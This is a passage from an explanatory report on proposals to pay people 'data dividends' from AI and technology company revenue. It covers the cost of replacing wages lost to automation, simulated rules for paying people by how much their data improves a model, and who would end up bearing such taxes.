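The two figures for 2026 differ so much because 3 percent of the economy is $960 billion, which presumably includes chips, data centres and many other things as well as sales of AI models. Money spent on a data centre isn't available to pay people for data. Even the $160 would take more than half of the developers' sales.

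Posner and Weyl anticipate the objection that one more person's data adds very little. They point out that a speech recogniser is mostly useless until it is very accurate, so the last few percentage points of accuracy may be worth more than the first 90. This is a good reason to think large amounts of extra data can stay valuable. But those last few points may take as much data as all the earlier progress, so the gain would still have to be divided among a great many people.

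Weyl has also given estimates that depend on how much work computers take over. The Japan Times (2019) reports $500 a year at the time and $20,000 about 15 years later, when computers would do a third of all jobs, according to some projections. Payments for data would then rise as wages were lost, as displaced workers would need. But that depends on people's claim on AI revenue growing with the revenue, even if developers learn to manage with less of their data.

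### What it would take to replace lost pay

The same formula shows how much revenue a government would have to tax to pay people $6,400 a year. The table compares paying all adults with paying only people who have lost jobs.

| Who gets $6,400 a year | People | Yearly cost | Revenue needed at a 5 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American adults | 270 million | $1.7 trillion | $35 trillion |
| People who lost long-held jobs in 2023–2025 | 3.3 million | $21 billion | $420 billion |
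| People who lose jobs to AI in one year, at the April 2026 rate | 192,000 | $1.2 billion | $25 billion |

To pay every adult, a 5 percent tax would have to apply to an amount larger than the American economy's annual output. If the government taxed only the $2 trillion in revenue that Hughes had in mind, the rate would have to be 86 percent.

Paying only the people who lost long-held jobs would take about 1 percent of the same $2 trillion. Because the losses last so long, the number of people receiving payments would grow each year. At 192,000 newly displaced people a year, about 3.8 million would be receiving payments after twenty years, costing nearly $25 billion a year. The cost would be higher if AI displaced more people each year, and first-year losses are also larger, at about $16,000 per person before benefits. Still, a tax on companies that use data could plausibly raise this much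 now, whereas replacing $6,400 for everyone would have to wait for an enormous increase in revenue.

A scheme that pays people according to the wages they have lost is social insurance, because their data has no effect on the payment. A displaced machinist would get the full amount even if he had never been online, and a woman who had written thousands of posts would get nothing if she still had her job. AI companies' use of people's data might be a reason to tax them instead of everyone else, but income tax could fund the same payments.

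If the government insured the whole difference between a displaced worker's old and new pay, she would gain nothing from finding a slightly better job. Covering half the loss would leave her a reason to look for one and cut the yearly cost for the 3.3 million to about $11 billion. The government would also have to decide who lost a job because of AI, unless it covered everyone who had been laid off.

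Some plans tie the payment more closely to data. In *AI and Captured Capital*, Ajunwa considers requiring companies that automate with their workers' data to pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. Another option is to treat the data as the workers' investment in the automation and give them part of the gains. Kathryn Sullivan would have a good claim under the second option, because she wrote and tested the chatbot's scripts. A call centre worker whose employer bought a chatbot trained on other companies' calls would have a weaker claim, though she might lose just as much.

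### Paying people for what their data adds

An equal dividend may seem unfair to people who contributed a lot. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulated paying people according to how much their data improved a model. It used ten datasets, covering tasks such as predicting incomes, diagnosing heart disease and judging whether a review is favourable.

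They estimated how much worse or better each model would do without a given record. A record can have a negative effect, and they assumed that nobody would have to pay for having supplied one. So they needed a rule for turning the effects into payments, and they tried four:

- Shifting raises every score by the same amount until the lowest is zero, then pays in proportion.
- The absolute value rule ignores whether a record helped or hurt, and pays more for larger effects.
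- Clipping pays nothing for harmful records and pays for the rest in proportion.
- Binning pays records at or above the median twice as much as the others.

The absolute value rule makes some sense because a harmful record can reveal a flaw in the model. For instance, a model may misread a handwritten 7 with a bar through it if its training data included none. An invented example with five people and $100 to share shows that the choice of rule matters a great deal.

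| Effect on the model | Shifting | Absolute value | Clipping | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | $0 | $96 | $0 | $12.50 |
| −1 | $25 | $1 | $0 | $12.50 |
| 0 | $25 | $0 | $0 | $25 |
| 1 | $25 | $1 | $33 | $25 |
| 2 | $25 | $2 | $67 | $25 |

Vincent and colleagues measured inequality in the simulations with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and 100 if one person gets everything. For American incomes it was 39. When each person had supplied one record, the shifting rule produced fairly equal payments. Under the absolute value and clipping rules, the index sometimes reached about 80. In one case, a small group earned 25 to 50 times the average. If the average were Hughes's $400, those people would get $10,000 to $20,000, and most others would get less than $400.

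Product reviews caused a different problem. A few people write a large share of them, so even paying the same amount for every review led to very unequal payments. Vincent and colleagues found that they could largely avoid this by adding up the effects of all of a person's reviews before shifting, which kept the Gini index from rising above 1.6.

Payments also differed between groups. Under the absolute value rule, the median man received 2.5 times as much as the median woman for data used to predict incomes. People under 40 received 1.5 times as much as older people for data used to judge credit. Averaged over all the comparisons, the lower-paid group's median payment was 24 percent of the higher-paid group's under clipping, 56 percent under the absolute value rule and 70 percent under binning. Shifting produced almost no gap. People can't change their age to make their data more useful,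 so these differences are hard to see as rewards for effort.

The estimates may also be wrong. To check them, Vincent and colleagues removed 100 records from each dataset, one at a time, retraining the models each time. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.93 for the simplest type of model, but only 0.24 for a neural network. Today's AI systems are vastly larger neural networks, so payments based on such estimates could be close to random. Binning limits the harm because an error can at most halve someone's payment.

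Paying an equal amount for every record gave nearly the same result as shifting, and it requires no computation or access to the companies' models. Equal payments per person therefore seem both better and simpler for a dividend meant to reduce inequality. People who have lost their jobs also need to know how much they will get, and they couldn't predict a payment that changed whenever a developer retrained its model.

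### Who would pay the tax?

A company that has to pay people for their data may recover the money by charging them more. Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018) uses a simple model to show how this could happen. Suppose a monopoly sells a subscription that is worth $100 a year to a user, after allowing for her dislike of sharing data, and charges her $100. If a law makes the company pay her $20 for her data, subscribing becomes worth $120 to her, so the company raises the price to $120 and she is no better off.

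Users can gain, however, if the service is free and funded by advertising, because the company can't recover the payment through the price as long as the service stays free. But the company will use less data, much as a minimum wage can lead an employer to hire fewer people. Users who like having their data used, for example because it improves their search results, could be worse off even after being paid. Digitopoly's model leaves out the harm one person's data can do to others, which would be a reason to want companies to use less data.

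A dividend funded by a tax on revenue pays users the same amount however much data they share, so it gives them no reason to share more. A 5 percent tax on Meta's revenue would cost it about $3.35 per user a year. Its operating income is about $22 per user, so it could pay the tax without charging for Facebook. And if an extra advertisement costs almost nothing to show, the advertising prices that earned Meta the most before the tax will still earn it the most afterward.

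Free services with thin margins are more at risk. If a user brings in $2 a year and costs $1.95 to serve, a 5 percent tax turns a profit of 5 cents into a loss of 5 cents. The company might then stop serving her or start charging. A tax per user, as in the Berggruen plan, could be harder on these services, because they would owe as much for a user who brings in $2 as Meta would for one who brings in $290.

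Hughes would also tax retailers, and a supermarket that keeps 2 percent of its revenue as profit can't absorb a 5 percent tax, so it would have to raise prices by about 5 percent. If every taxed company did this, a couple receiving $800 in dividends would lose money once they spent more than about $15,000 a year at those companies. People with little to spend, including many who had lost their jobs, would still gain, but much of the money would come from other customers instead of technology companies.

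Sanders's tax would fall mainly on shareholders, since taking half of a company's existing stock doesn't make its services more expensive to provide. But it could discourage future investment. An AI start-up that expected to lose half its stock on reaching $200 million in sales would find it harder to raise money, and its owners would have good reason to keep sales below that level or move the company abroad.
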